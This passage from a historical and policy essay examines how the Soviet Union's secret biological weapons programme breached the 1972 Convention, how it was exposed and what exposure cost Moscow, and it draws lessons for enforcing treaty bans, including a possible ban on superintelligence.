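The three men came from different institutes and ranks, so their agreement is some evidence that their accounts are accurate. But they were not fully independent witnesses, because Western officials had known Pasechnik's story for more than two years by the time Alibek and Popov arrived, and would probably have asked them about it. The table therefore separates claims that visits or documents confirm from those that depend on insiders alone.

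| Standing | Claim | Made by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Biopreparat worked on an illegal weapons programme | All three | Yeltsin's admission of 1992 and Zaikov's 1990 memorandum to Gorbachev |
| Confirmed | Civilian institutes had large, secure laboratories with test chambers | Pasechnik, Alibek | The visit of January 1991 |
| Partly confirmed | The Sverdlovsk anthrax escaped from a military weapons plant | Alibek | The map of victims confirms the escape, but only insiders describe the production |
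| Supported by insiders | Scientists altered germs to defeat medicines | All three | Matching accounts from several institutes |
| Supported by insiders | Koltsovo developed smallpox as a weapon | Alibek | Other informants agree, but the hosts of 1991 denied having the virus |
| Unconfirmed | The army stored hundreds of tons of anthrax weapons | Alibek | Better evidence exists for production capacity than for stocks |
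| Unconfirmed | Long-range missiles were to carry germs | Alibek | Leitenberg finds that the work stalled |
| Unconfirmed | Scientists combined smallpox with other viruses | Alibek | No visitor or published document has confirmed a finished result |
| Unconfirmed | Soviet forces used tularaemia at Stalingrad | Alibek | Second-hand, and Leitenberg rejects it |

The witnesses' claims about the programme's organisation and purpose, which they knew from their own work, have held up best. Their claims about finished weapons and wartime use, which the army handled, are the weakest. Davis repeats the missile claim in a stronger form, writing that missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985. This is hard to reconcile with Alibek's statement that the Soviet Union was still preparing such a missile in 1988. Davis was more cautious about the combined viruses, telling Frontline that this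 work was probably "at the edge" of what the programme was attempting. Asked whether the Soviets had made a "super plague", he said it was very difficult to tell.

The defectors could tell the West least about the three military institutes, which Western experts had still not visited when Davis wrote in 1999. Davis had spent years questioning defectors, but the open questions in his article still included what became of the germ cultures kept for wartime production and whether there had been a weapon based in space.

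### How long should such a secret last?

Pasechnik left about fifteen years after the Convention came into force. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to judge whether that is a long time for so many people to keep a secret. His formula is

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − q)^N])

where N is the number of people who share the secret, q is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, t is the number of years, and L is the chance that it has come out by then. Grimes writes p for the individual rate; q avoids confusion with the chance of being caught in the breach condition. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year.

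Grimes estimated q from three American scandals: mass surveillance by the National Security Agency; the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. The surveillance case, with 30,000 staff and six years of secrecy, gave the lowest rate, 4.09 leaks per million people a year.

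Suppose 30,000 people shared the Soviet secret. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^30,000, or about 0.115. The chance that nobody exposes the secret over fifteen years is e^(−15 × 0.115), or about 0.18, so the chance that someone does is about 82 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of people.

| People who share the secret | Chance of exposure within 15 years | Years until exposure is as likely as not |
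|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.5% | about 680 |
| 2,000 | 11.5% | about 85 |
| 30,000 | 82% | 6 |
| 60,000 | 96% | about 3 |

The last row is close to Davis's total of 65,000 for Biopreparat and the military sites together. At that size, the programme kept its secret about five times as long as the model predicts. With 30,000 people, the model gives it an 18 per cent chance of staying secret for fifteen years, so lasting that long would have been lucky but not astonishing.

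Grimes says that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count towards N. This seems to favour the first row, since perhaps 200 to 300 Biopreparat employees were officially cleared to know that the work was offensive. But he calculated his lowest rate from the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing of the surveillance. Applying that rate to a small group of fully informed people makes the secret look much safer than it was. The FBI case involved only 500 people and gave a rate about sixty times higher. At that rate, even 250 people would have a 59 per cent chance of exposing the secret within fifteen years. It is probably fairest to compare Biopreparat's entire staff with the NSA's, which gives the earlier figures of 82 and 96 per cent.

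The formula needed a correction for groups whose size changes over time. A pseudonymous reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that when the number of people fell, Grimes's curves showed the chance of past exposure falling too, which is impossible because a secret can't become unexposed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication by time, t, with a sum of the risk at each moment. This matters for Biopreparat because it did not start with a full staff. If its staff had grown steadily from zero to 30,000 over fifteen years, the corrected formula would give about a 59 per cent chance of exposure instead of 82 per cent.

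In the same exchange, another reader objected that three cases, one of which differed from the others by a factor of more than fifty, cannot support a general rate. The journal's editor replied that there had been no estimates before, and that Grimes had used the lowest of the three rates. Both are right, but the objection matters more here because all three cases come from an open society. Edward Snowden could take the surveillance story to newspapers that were free to print it. The FBI's whistle-blower wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before he exposed the problem. A Soviet scientist who tried either would have had to get past the two KGB departments in his institute. He could not publish at home, and he needed official permission to go abroad.

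The model also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Word of the Sverdlovsk accident reached the West within months, but the Soviet government cast doubt on it for more than a decade. Grimes concedes that his rate may be too high, because all three secrets in his sample came out and it cannot include secrets that people are still keeping.

The timing of the departures is the best evidence that no single rate fits the Soviet case. No senior scientist is known to have exposed the programme in its first fifteen years under the Convention. Between late 1989 and the end of 1992, Pasechnik, Alibek, Popov and another scientist from Pasechnik's institute left, as travel became easier and the Soviet state fell apart. They may have felt troubled by their work for years, but until then they had no safe way to leave and nobody to tell.

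## What discovery cost the Soviet Union and Russia

The British and American governments could not use Pasechnik's information to get an inquiry through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and a public quarrel would have put their other business with Moscow at risk. They decided to complain privately to Soviet leaders, but they were slow to do it. President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989, about five weeks after the defection, and did not mention germ weapons.

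### The protests of 1990

Soviet officials used the delay to prepare their answers. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) summarises Kremlin papers collected by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, and first disclosed in Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. According to a note of 19 December 1989, senior officials had decided to go on blaming the Sverdlovsk outbreak on natural causes, though the note contains a hint of a link to the military compound. In January the foreign ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution under which Moscow would have told the West that it was investigating the outbreak and offered to exchange some information. Defence minister Yazov objected that any exchange would contradict all the earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The foreign ministry struck out the passage a day later. Katayev and a colleague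 still complained that the deputy minister, Karpov, had "no right to disclose" anything about biological weapons in such a draft.

Yazov had a point. After fifteen years of false statements, even a small admission would have been damaging because it would have exposed earlier lies.

The British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg told Congress that this happened in mid-March, but that is probably a slip, since he himself counts the later approaches from May. The May date also fits a letter about the programme that Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary for the arms industry, sent to Gorbachev on 15 May. Hoffman treats the letter as a response to the ambassadors' visit.

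Two days after Zaikov's letter, the American secretary of state, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Shevardnadze, drove to see the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed the Soviet army's virus institute. Only two interpreters were in the car with them. Baker handed over a short paper on what the United States knew. He recalled Shevardnadze replying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Bush spoke to Gorbachev about it privately at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. By Leitenberg's count, Bush, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher and their officials had raised the matter as many as fifteen times by July 1991.

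### Why London and Washington kept it quiet

The agenda of the June summit suggests the main reason. The National Security Archive's *Washington Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020) lists the future of Europe, German unification, the Soviet economic crisis and Moscow's stand-off with the Baltic republics. Western leaders wanted Gorbachev to accept a united Germany, and they feared what might follow if he lost power. They were also negotiating treaties with him on conventional forces in Europe and on long-range nuclear missiles. American senators would have been reluctant to ratify new agreements with a government just shown to be cheating on an old one.

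This explanation is largely inferred from the timing of events, but it is supported by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the official visits between the three countries. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002), a chapter on the efforts to investigate the programme, he writes that the politics of the time moderated the pressure the two governments could apply, and that no investigation could conceivably have taken place earlier. On his account, Gorbachev's reforms made an investigation possible, and the wish to protect those reforms limited how hard anyone pushed.

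Washington still publicly accused Moscow of violating the Convention, in a report to Congress in 1990 and at the treaty's third Review Conference in 1991, according to NTI. American officials had been making that charge for a decade, and Moscow was used to denying it. The two governments kept the new evidence private, and it would have been much harder to dismiss.

### What Gorbachev knew

Leitenberg says the Politburo papers prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme while he was denying it to Bush, Thatcher and Baker. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear, but concludes that Zaikov's letter gave him some of the details. The two accounts are compatible on the denials to Western leaders, which came after the letter. The Spectator (1993) reported that Gorbachev "flatly denied" the allegations when British and American leaders raised them at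 summits.

Gorbachev may still have been misinformed about the programme's extent. Zaikov wrote the letter at his request, but Hoffman describes it as very selective. Gorbachev therefore knew that his denials were false, but he probably did not know enough to make a full confession, had he wanted to.

On 27 and 30 July 1990, the officials who had the most to hide met in Zaikov's office to draft the reply that Foreign Minister Shevardnadze would give Baker when the two next met. The text included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to the episode as an unpleasant story that he did not intend to tell, and added that lying is "always unproductive".

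The usual explanation for why Gorbachev did not close the programme is that he was too weak politically. The Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe was breaking up, food was short in the cities, Yeltsin was beginning to challenge him, and in late 1990 he turned for support to hardliners in the army and the KGB. Leitenberg calls this the weakest period of his rule.

Weakness cannot be the whole answer, because in November 1990 Gorbachev signed the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which required the Soviet army to give up tens of thousands of tanks and other weapons. His generals disliked that too. But everyone knew the tanks existed, so he could openly trade them for something in return. He could not bargain with germ weapons without first admitting to them, which would have damaged his reputation abroad and given his opponents at home a new grievance. Secrecy also left him dependent on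 the defence ministry to learn whether anyone had obeyed his orders.

### The visits and the demand for reciprocity

In 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British specialists to visit Biopreparat's institutes, an invitation Kelly describes as unilateral and unreserved. The two sides then spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the size of the team, the boundaries of each site, the rules on recording and the vaccinations the visitors needed. The delay gave the Soviet authorities time to prepare the four institutes for the January 1991 visit. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and an enclosed milling machine was for grinding salt. At Obolensk they kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories by citing a quarantine that Kelly calls spurious.

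By late 1990 Soviet negotiators were also asking for return visits to the United States and Britain. They may have needed these to persuade their own institute directors to admit foreign visitors, and Kelly concedes that reciprocity kept the process going. But Britain and the United States had wanted to investigate the Soviet Union, and reciprocity turned the process into an exchange between supposed equals in which the Soviets could make accusations of their own.

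The Soviet team that Alibek joined in December 1991 inspected three military sites and a vaccine contractor in the United States. Although much of the old weapons equipment was derelict, the Soviet side claimed the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. The claim was weak, but it was similar enough to the Western complaint about the Soviet Union to confuse the dispute.

### Yeltsin's decree and the Trilateral Statement

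The Soviet Union dissolved that month, and Russia inherited its place in the Convention, including the role of depositary. Unlike Gorbachev, Yeltsin admitted the programme to Bush, in early 1992, and in April he issued a decree prohibiting offensive work. According to Leitenberg, he also promised to dismiss the officers who had run the programme and had advised him that January to continue it. They kept their jobs, and NTI reports that several took charge of Russian biological defence or of the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament.

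These officers had a chance to shape Russia's official declaration. In 1991 the parties to the Convention had agreed to declare their past weapons programmes as part of the voluntary exchange of information. Russia's declaration, submitted in 1992, left out Biopreparat, the Sverdlovsk accident and the work on altering germs. Another defector meanwhile told the British that offensive research was continuing at some sites in defiance of Yeltsin's decree. On 22 August the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, protested again.

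Officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992, and on 14 September their governments issued the Trilateral Statement, in which they reaffirmed their commitment to the Convention. According to the statement, Russia had stopped offensive research, taken apart its production lines, closed its test facilities and dissolved the defence ministry department responsible. Russia agreed to let the others visit any non-military biological site at any time, provided they respected commercial secrets. The three governments also planned working groups on matters such as converting laboratories, exchanging scientists and sharing confidential histories of their old programmes. According to Kelly, they carried out none of these plans except the visits to civilian sites.

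Accounts differ on whether Russia also promised to open its military institutes. Leitenberg writes that it did. In Kelly's summary, Russia promised visits at any time only to non-military sites, and the negotiators soon became absorbed in working out procedures for the military ones. Kelly's version is more detailed and fits better with what followed, because a clear promise of access to military sites would have left Russia's negotiators less room to spend the next three years discussing the conditions.

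The first test of the new openness came in November 1992, when a Russian commission ordered by Yeltsin held an inquiry at Pasechnik's old institute. American and British officials attended as observers, but they ended up asking the questions while the Russian academics on the commission watched. The commission concluded that nothing improper was going on. The observers left frustrated by the superficial inquiry and by the nature of the work they saw continuing there.

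### How the talks ended

American and British teams made four more visits, to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993 and to Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. It was their second visit to Obolensk. The rules required only 24 hours' notice, though the visitors sometimes gave a weekend's notice. The definition of a site was a more serious obstacle. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors suspected. The Russians used legal ownership to decide where a site ended, and offered access to the neighbouring premises only if the visitors gave up one of their other visits.

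Even so, the teams saw signs of post-1975 weapons work at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. They found hardened buildings for large-scale production, test chambers, and space for weapon-filling lines. Kelly thought the visits confirmed Western intelligence but produced no "smoking gun". The reports remain classified, so outsiders must rely on the word of participants such as Kelly and Davis, who had both worked on the subject for the British government.

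The Russians' turn came in February 1994, when they visited an animal disease centre and two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer. In March they visited Evans Medical in Liverpool. One Pfizer site, at Vigo in Indiana, had been a wartime germ weapons plant, and its surviving equipment plainly dated from the 1940s. The Russians suspected Evans of making anthrax. The company had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War, and its managers answered the visitors' questions easily.

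Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks this experience turned the American drug industry against inspections and helped lead the United States to reject a draft agreement on checking compliance with the Convention in July 2001. The kind of inspections it would have allowed might have exposed the Soviet breach sooner.

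At talks in London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave confidential accounts of their own former programmes. Russia did not present its account until October, and it fell well short of what the Americans and British had expected. Russian negotiators wanted agreement on "Rules of the Road" for future visits, including a two-day limit and narrow definitions of each site. They also brought up the issue of access to American and British laboratories in other countries. No further round of visits took place.

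Leitenberg blames Russia for destroying the negotiations. Kelly agrees that Russian obstruction was a major cause, but he also describes a lack of collective resolve. In the last event he records, the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, in April 1996, and Christopher never answered. By then Washington had other problems with Russia that looked easier to solve, so the Russian generals only had to wait for their visitors to lose interest.

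It is harder to judge how much of this was Yeltsin's fault. Leitenberg calls him inept and uninterested, and says he ignored repeated appeals from President Clinton. Yeltsin could tell the truth more freely than Gorbachev because he could blame the programme on the regime he had replaced. He used that freedom once, in 1992, and then left the work to the people with the most reason to obstruct it. A president who cared more might still have failed, but he could have dismissed those people.

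The military institutes stayed closed to outsiders. NTI lists four: those at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiev Posad (formerly Zagorsk), and the military medical institute in St Petersburg. The American senator Richard Lugar, who co-sponsored the law that funded disarmament aid to Russia, once travelled to Kirov after hints that he would be let in, but officials turned him away at the last minute.

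### Western money for the laboratories

Foreign funding gave outsiders access to the civilian institutes that diplomacy had failed to secure. Thousands of weapons scientists stopped receiving their pay after 1992, and Western governments worried that they would sell their skills. The United States, the European Union, Japan and others financed the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which offered the scientists grants for peaceful research. The grants were worth about $400 to $700 a month, when even senior scientists earned an average of $100. By early 1999, according to Issues in Science and Technology, the centre had spent nearly $190 million.

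Little of this went to biologists at first, because the centre was set up mainly for nuclear and missile experts. In 1996 only 4 per cent of its projects involved former germ weapons specialists. By 1998 the share had risen to about 15 per cent, but biologists were still only 1,055 of the 17,800 scientists receiving grants, or about 6 per cent. A separate American programme spent almost $800 million on reducing biological threats in the former Soviet republics between the financial years 1997 and 2009, but only about $100 million of it went to Russia.

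Some members of Congress objected that joint research on dangerous diseases would help Russia keep its weapons teams together. The worry was fair, since many directors of the secret work were still in charge. Supporters replied that Russian scientists would study these germs anyway, and that collaboration let Americans into once top-secret laboratories. The results mostly favour the supporters. Leitenberg credits the aid with giving outsiders access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, and assurance that later work there was legitimate. He finds that almost no weapons knowledge or material spread to other countries. NTI is less confident and cites reports that at least five scientists went to Iran, which offered some of their colleagues as much as $5,000 a month.

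The Western aid makes it difficult to describe exposure as a punishment. The institute at Obolensk lost 54 per cent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, but this was because of Yeltsin's decree and the collapse of the Russian budget, and Western governments were trying to limit the harm. They did later withhold some money. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002) reports that in April 2002 the American administration declined to certify that Russia was complying with the Convention, which hampered America's own threat reduction programme. Withholding this aid was a weak sanction, because the United States wanted the dangerous laboratories secured at least as much as Russia did. In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the aid arrangement and could pay for such work itself.

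### Iraq after 1991

Iraq also had a secret germ weapons programme, and it suffered far more than Moscow did when the programme was exposed. By Iraq's own account, the work dated from at least 1974 and was initially run by an organisation that appeared civilian. Davis reports that, according to Iraq, its army had 25 missiles ready with biological warheads by the end of 1990. Iraq had signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so its legal position differed from Moscow's.

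After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to admit a UN commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. The Council had imposed sanctions in August 1990 over the invasion, and it now made disarmament a condition of lifting the ban on Iraqi oil exports.

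| | Soviet Union and Russia | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for inspections | An invitation, then a joint statement | A binding Security Council resolution |
| Military sites | The germ weapons institutes stayed closed | Inspectors had a right to enter |
| Return visits | To American and British sites | None |
| Economic treatment | Aid, some of it later held back | Sanctions |
| Production plants | Partial dismantling and conversion | UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam in 1996 |

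Al Hakam was Iraq's main factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq claimed that it made protein for animal feed, a cover story much like those used for Soviet factories, and the claim helped the factory survive for five years after the war. In the autumn of 1997, UNSCOM found an Iraqi document on the purchase of a large fermentation vessel, supposedly also for animal feed. An official Russian delegation had agreed in July 1995 to sell it to Iraq. It is not known whether the vessel arrived.

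Kelly, who also worked for UNSCOM, saw a close parallel between the governments in Moscow and Baghdad. Both denied everything until a defector gave a credible account, then admitted part of the truth while leaving serious doubts about what they had kept. Even compulsory inspections did not settle those doubts in Iraq, because inspectors destroyed the factory but could not prove that nothing else existed. Davis wrote in 1999 that UNSCOM had no confidence that Iraq had given up its programme, but American searchers found no biological weapons after the 2003 invasion.

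Unlike the Soviet Union, Iraq had no veto and no nuclear weapons, and it had just lost a war. Its low rank alone had brought it few penalties. Before 1990 it already lacked a veto, but nobody inspected its germ weapons sites, and it used chemical weapons against Iran throughout much of the 1980s without facing anything like Resolution 687. The inspections came only after its defeat, when the victors could set the terms of the ceasefire.

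In 1992 Russia was poor, dependent on Western help and led by a president who had admitted the breach. It had lost an empire, but no foreign army had defeated it, and it still had its nuclear weapons and its veto on the UN Security Council. It accepted visits to civilian laboratories but kept the military ones closed. Political and economic collapse therefore did not have the same effect as Iraq's military defeat. Great-power status mattered mainly because nobody was going to fight a nuclear power over its laboratories, and because the veto blocked the legal route that the Council used against Iraq. With only two countries to compare, this explanation is plausible but not proven.

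In the breach condition, C, the loss from being caught, depends on what other governments are willing and able to do after they find out. Suppose again that the chance of exposure over eighteen years is 30 in 100. If exposure would mean a loss of 100 units, cheating is worthwhile only if it gains more than 30. If the other governments need the cheat's cooperation and impose a loss of only 10, the gain only has to exceed 3. British and American leaders had sound reasons for protecting Gorbachev, and German unification was probably worth more to them than a confession. But any government watching could have concluded that a great power caught breaking the Convention would face private letters, negotiated visits and offers of aid.

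### Current allegations against Russia

Russia now denies having an offensive programme, and American judgements about it have varied. In 2005 the State Department worried that some Russian defensive research could also be used for weapons. Its 2010 report found "no indications" that such research had a purpose inconsistent with the Convention, while its 2013 report called the purpose unclear. But in April 2025 the department reported that Russia maintains an offensive biological warfare programme in violation of the Convention, according to HuffPost Greece's *Θάνατος σε εργαστήριο πανώλης στη Σιβηρία* (2026), which cites Radio Free Europe. Moscow says its laboratories develop vaccines and protect the public from epidemics.

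The American statement is one government's finding, not the result of an international inspection. There is some reason to take it seriously, because American agencies were right about the Soviet programme in the 1980s, when many scientists doubted them. But those agencies were wrong about yellow rain in the same years, and outsiders again cannot examine the secret evidence.

Russian leaders have added to the suspicion, though their remarks do not establish that a programme exists. In a February 2012 newspaper article, Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, included "genetic" weapons in a list of arms based on new physical principles. Leitenberg reads this as a task Putin set for the defence ministry, and points out that the Convention would forbid such weapons. NTI notes that Putin did not say Russia would build them, though the defence minister said the following month that his ministry had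 a plan to carry out the task.

The death of a 28-year-old laboratory worker at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute in Siberia on 2 October 2026 has revived the subject. Khaleej Times' *Dozens quarantined in Siberia after plague institute lab worker dies* (2026) reports that the authorities attributed her death to pneumonia of unknown origin and quarantined people who had been in contact with her. Rumours spread that she had dropped a test tube of live bacteria. Russia's health watchdog said the institute had found no evidence of an accident, and officials said that nothing linked her death to her work.

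Official accounts did not fully agree. Geo News' *'Mysterious' virus kills Russian lab worker* (2026), relaying CNN, quotes the head of the neighbouring republic of Buryatia as saying she died "possibly from plague". It also cites unofficial reports that nearly 200 people were under observation. The State Department urged Russia to share accurate information. Mint's *Russia lab worker dies of 'severe pneumonia', sparking plague scare* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization said it was asking the Russian authorities to verify the event, including the laboratory results and the reasons for tracing contacts.

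The death attracted attention abroad because the institute belongs to the anti-plague network that did supporting research for the Soviet programme. But plague occurs naturally among wild rodents in Siberia, so a public health laboratory there has good reason to study it. Even if tests confirm that she caught plague at work, that would indicate an accident, not a weapons programme.

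## Whether the ban restrained anyone, and how typical the case is

The Soviet Union broke the Convention for most of two decades and faced few consequences when other governments found out. One conclusion is that the ban was only talk, and that governments do whatever their power and interests allow. A more hopeful view is that the ban must have put some pressure on Moscow, because the government took on the burden of secrecy when it could have left the treaty on three months' notice and built its weapons openly. A third view is that such rules restrain only weak states. Political scientists have developed versions of all three, mostly by studying other weapons.

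### Use and possession

Most research on weapons taboos is about the use of weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders held back from using nuclear weapons after 1945 partly because they came to think of it as something a decent country does not do. Sceptics attribute this restraint to a shortage of suitable targets and fear of Soviet retaliation. Either way, the taboo she describes has not stopped governments from owning nuclear weapons, which nine states now have.

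To judge whether a rule survives a violation, Richard Price looks at how the violator justifies the act and how others respond, a test he borrows from earlier scholars. In *Taboo or not taboo* (2013), he applied it to that year's chemical attack in Syria, which killed about 1,400 people in a war that had already killed 100,000. Both sides denied responsibility. By his account, no country had been considering intervention before the attack, but the attack brought enough pressure on Syria to make it join the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that bans possession as well as use. Price concluded that the attack had strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons.

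He was too hopeful about Syria, which kept part of its arsenal, and international investigators blamed its government for later attacks. In October 2026, FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, a speech by Britain's foreign ministry to the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty, welcomed the destruction in August of 42 munitions left over from the old regime. Syria had by then been a party to the treaty for almost thirteen years and, like the Soviet Union, had kept weapons after signing a ban on possessing them.

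Price's test cannot be applied to a secret arsenal until somebody exposes it, whereas an attack has victims and usually witnesses, so other governments have to respond. When Pasechnik exposed the Soviet arsenal, the two halves of the test gave different results. Soviet leaders never claimed a right to germ weapons, even in private replies to Washington, which suggests that they thought the rule beyond challenge. But Britain and the United States responded with a series of confidential protests, which suggests that they gave enforcing the rule a lower priority than their other business. A ban on superintelligence would forbid building something, as the 1972 ban does, so that ban is a better guide to it than the taboos on using gas or nuclear weapons.

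### Was the ban only talk?

Stephen Krasner, another American political scientist, called the system of sovereign states "organized hypocrisy". According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the phrase means that the system rests on fictions of authority and control that do not match reality. In his 1999 book on sovereignty, Krasner argued that rulers mostly act on expected consequences, and that principles such as non-intervention can last for centuries while strong states break them whenever doing so serves their interests. His description fits the Soviet leadership of 1971 well, although he was not writing about arms control.

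To show that the ban restrained anyone, one would need an example of a government that wanted biological weapons and went without them because of the ban. Nixon's government is not an example, because it gave up the weapons before the treaty existed and doubted that they were much use. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Convention's meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and that the Convention had a major part in this. He may be right, but the weapons would also have stayed rare if they were hard to make and harder to use, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research suggests.

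American policy in the 1980s is better evidence of restraint. The Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union had large chemical and biological arsenals. In 1987 the United States resumed making chemical weapons, which it had stopped doing in 1969. No treaty then forbade states to own them. It did not resume making biological weapons, which the Convention did forbid, even though it was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of making them.

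The comparison is imperfect because American generals wanted chemical shells to deter Soviet chemical attacks in Europe, while few wanted germ weapons for any purpose. Still, a government that did not take its promises seriously could have kept a small germ weapons production line in reserve, and no evidence has emerged that the United States did. The ban probably restrained the United States, which had the least desire to break it.

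### The exit that Moscow did not take

A state can leave the Convention on three months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an analysis of 86 international agreements in which a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile, so most of them require longer notice than the Convention does. Yet no party has ever withdrawn, and no government today says that it has biological weapons.

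The breach condition compared cheating with abstaining. To compare it with leaving openly, let H be the cost of hiding the programme and W the cost of announcing a withdrawal, with p and C as before. If the Soviet leaders weighed these options at all, hiding looked better to them because

H + p × C < W

H was substantial, since it included the cover institutes, some lost scientific progress, and the lost deterrent value of an arsenal that had to stay secret. If p × C was small, as it seems to have been in 1971, W must have looked larger than H. To this extent, the fact that the Soviet Union did not withdraw shows that breaking the ban openly would have had serious consequences.

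The secrecy does not show why Soviet leaders preferred cheating to open withdrawal. Part of the reason may have been shame, or fear of losing the image of a country that only defended itself against germs. But withdrawing would also have freed the United States to rebuild its own arsenal and endangered détente, along with the Western credit and technology that Brezhnev reportedly wanted. A leader with no qualms about germ warfare could have chosen secrecy for those reasons. Cheating gives the greatest advantage while rivals obey the ban, and they are more likely to obey it if they think everyone else does.

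The Soviet Union had been hiding its germ weapons since 1928, decades before the ban, so only the extra secrecy after 1971 can count as evidence of the Convention's influence. It added a good deal of secrecy in those years, including disguising Biopreparat as a civilian organization and leaving the Convention's article containing the ban out of *Pravda*. The omission is the strongest evidence, because it kept the ban from Soviet readers, including scientists who were being asked to break it. Officials may have feared that these scientists would object on moral grounds, or only that they would talk.

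The Convention did little to restrain the Soviet Union while the programme was secret, but somewhat more once it was exposed. Finnemore (2009), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that unrestrained hypocrisy undermines other states' acceptance of a dominant power's leadership, though a judicious amount can help a government reconcile its ideals with its interests. She also argues that even principles a state mostly violates can have lasting political effects. She is writing about powers as dominant as the United States was after the Cold War, which the Soviet Union never was, but this last point applies to it too. The British and American ambassadors could protest in May 1990 only because Moscow had signed the Convention. Without it, the institutes at Obolensk and Koltsovo would have been lawful, and Yeltsin would have had no breach to admit.

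### Five other breaches

The cases below make it doubtful that hiding a breach is a reliable sign of a taboo. If it were, governments would hide breaches of rules that carry moral weight and be more open about breaches of other rules. The first four cases concern treaties, and the last concerns an order that Nixon gave his own government.

| Rule | Breach | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
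| The 1963 test ban, which forbids nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and underground tests that send debris across a border | Some Soviet and American underground tests leaked debris beyond their borders | Other countries detected the debris in the air | Diplomatic queries and protests; both states went on testing underground |
| The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards | The Soviet Union built one deep inland, near Krasnoyarsk | American satellites photographed it in 1983 | Moscow called it a space-tracking station, then admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it |
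| The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Russia developed and deployed the 9M729 cruise missile, according to the United States and NATO | American intelligence; Washington accused Russia publicly in 2014 | Russia denied it; the United States withdrew in August 2019 and the treaty ended |
| The Chemical Weapons Convention | Russia used Novichok nerve agents in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, according to the FCDO | The victims fell ill and laboratories identified the poison | Russia denied it; Western states expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions |
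| Nixon's order to destroy stocks of germs and toxins | CIA officers kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a little cobra venom | The agency's own search of its stores in 1975 | Public Senate hearings; the CIA gave up the toxin |

The Soviet effort to hide Biopreparat is weak evidence that anyone in Moscow felt a taboo against biological weapons, because governments evidently hide breaches of technical rules as well as moral ones. Nobody thinks it immoral to put a radar in Siberia instead of on the coast, or to build a missile that flies 600 kilometres instead of 400. Yet the Soviet Union lied about the radar for six years, and Russia, if the American account is right, hid the missile too. Vladimir Putin had complained openly about the INF Treaty since 2007 and could have withdrawn on six months' notice, but Russia stayed in and kept the benefit of a treaty that still bound the United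 States.

However, states often reject a rule openly when they no longer mind if the other side is free of it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after announcing that it wanted to build missile defences. France and China wanted to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so they stayed out of the 1963 ban and tested openly, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The test ban held up better than the others for practical more than moral reasons. Explosions in the atmosphere are very hard to hide, and the treaty still allowed tests underground. The Convention had neither advantage. The case in the table most like Biopreparat is the CIA's hoard of toxin, which gave off no signal that outsiders could detect. Both came to light through insiders, but American investigators could force a public hearing on the toxin within months.

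The toxin hoard also complicates the idea that the United States kept its word. Officers of one agency ignored a presidential order for about five years, in an open society with a free press. The quantity was tiny compared with anything in the Soviet programme, and there is no sign that Nixon or his successor knew about it. A government can therefore sincerely renounce a weapon and still fail to get rid of all of it.

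### Whether rank decides

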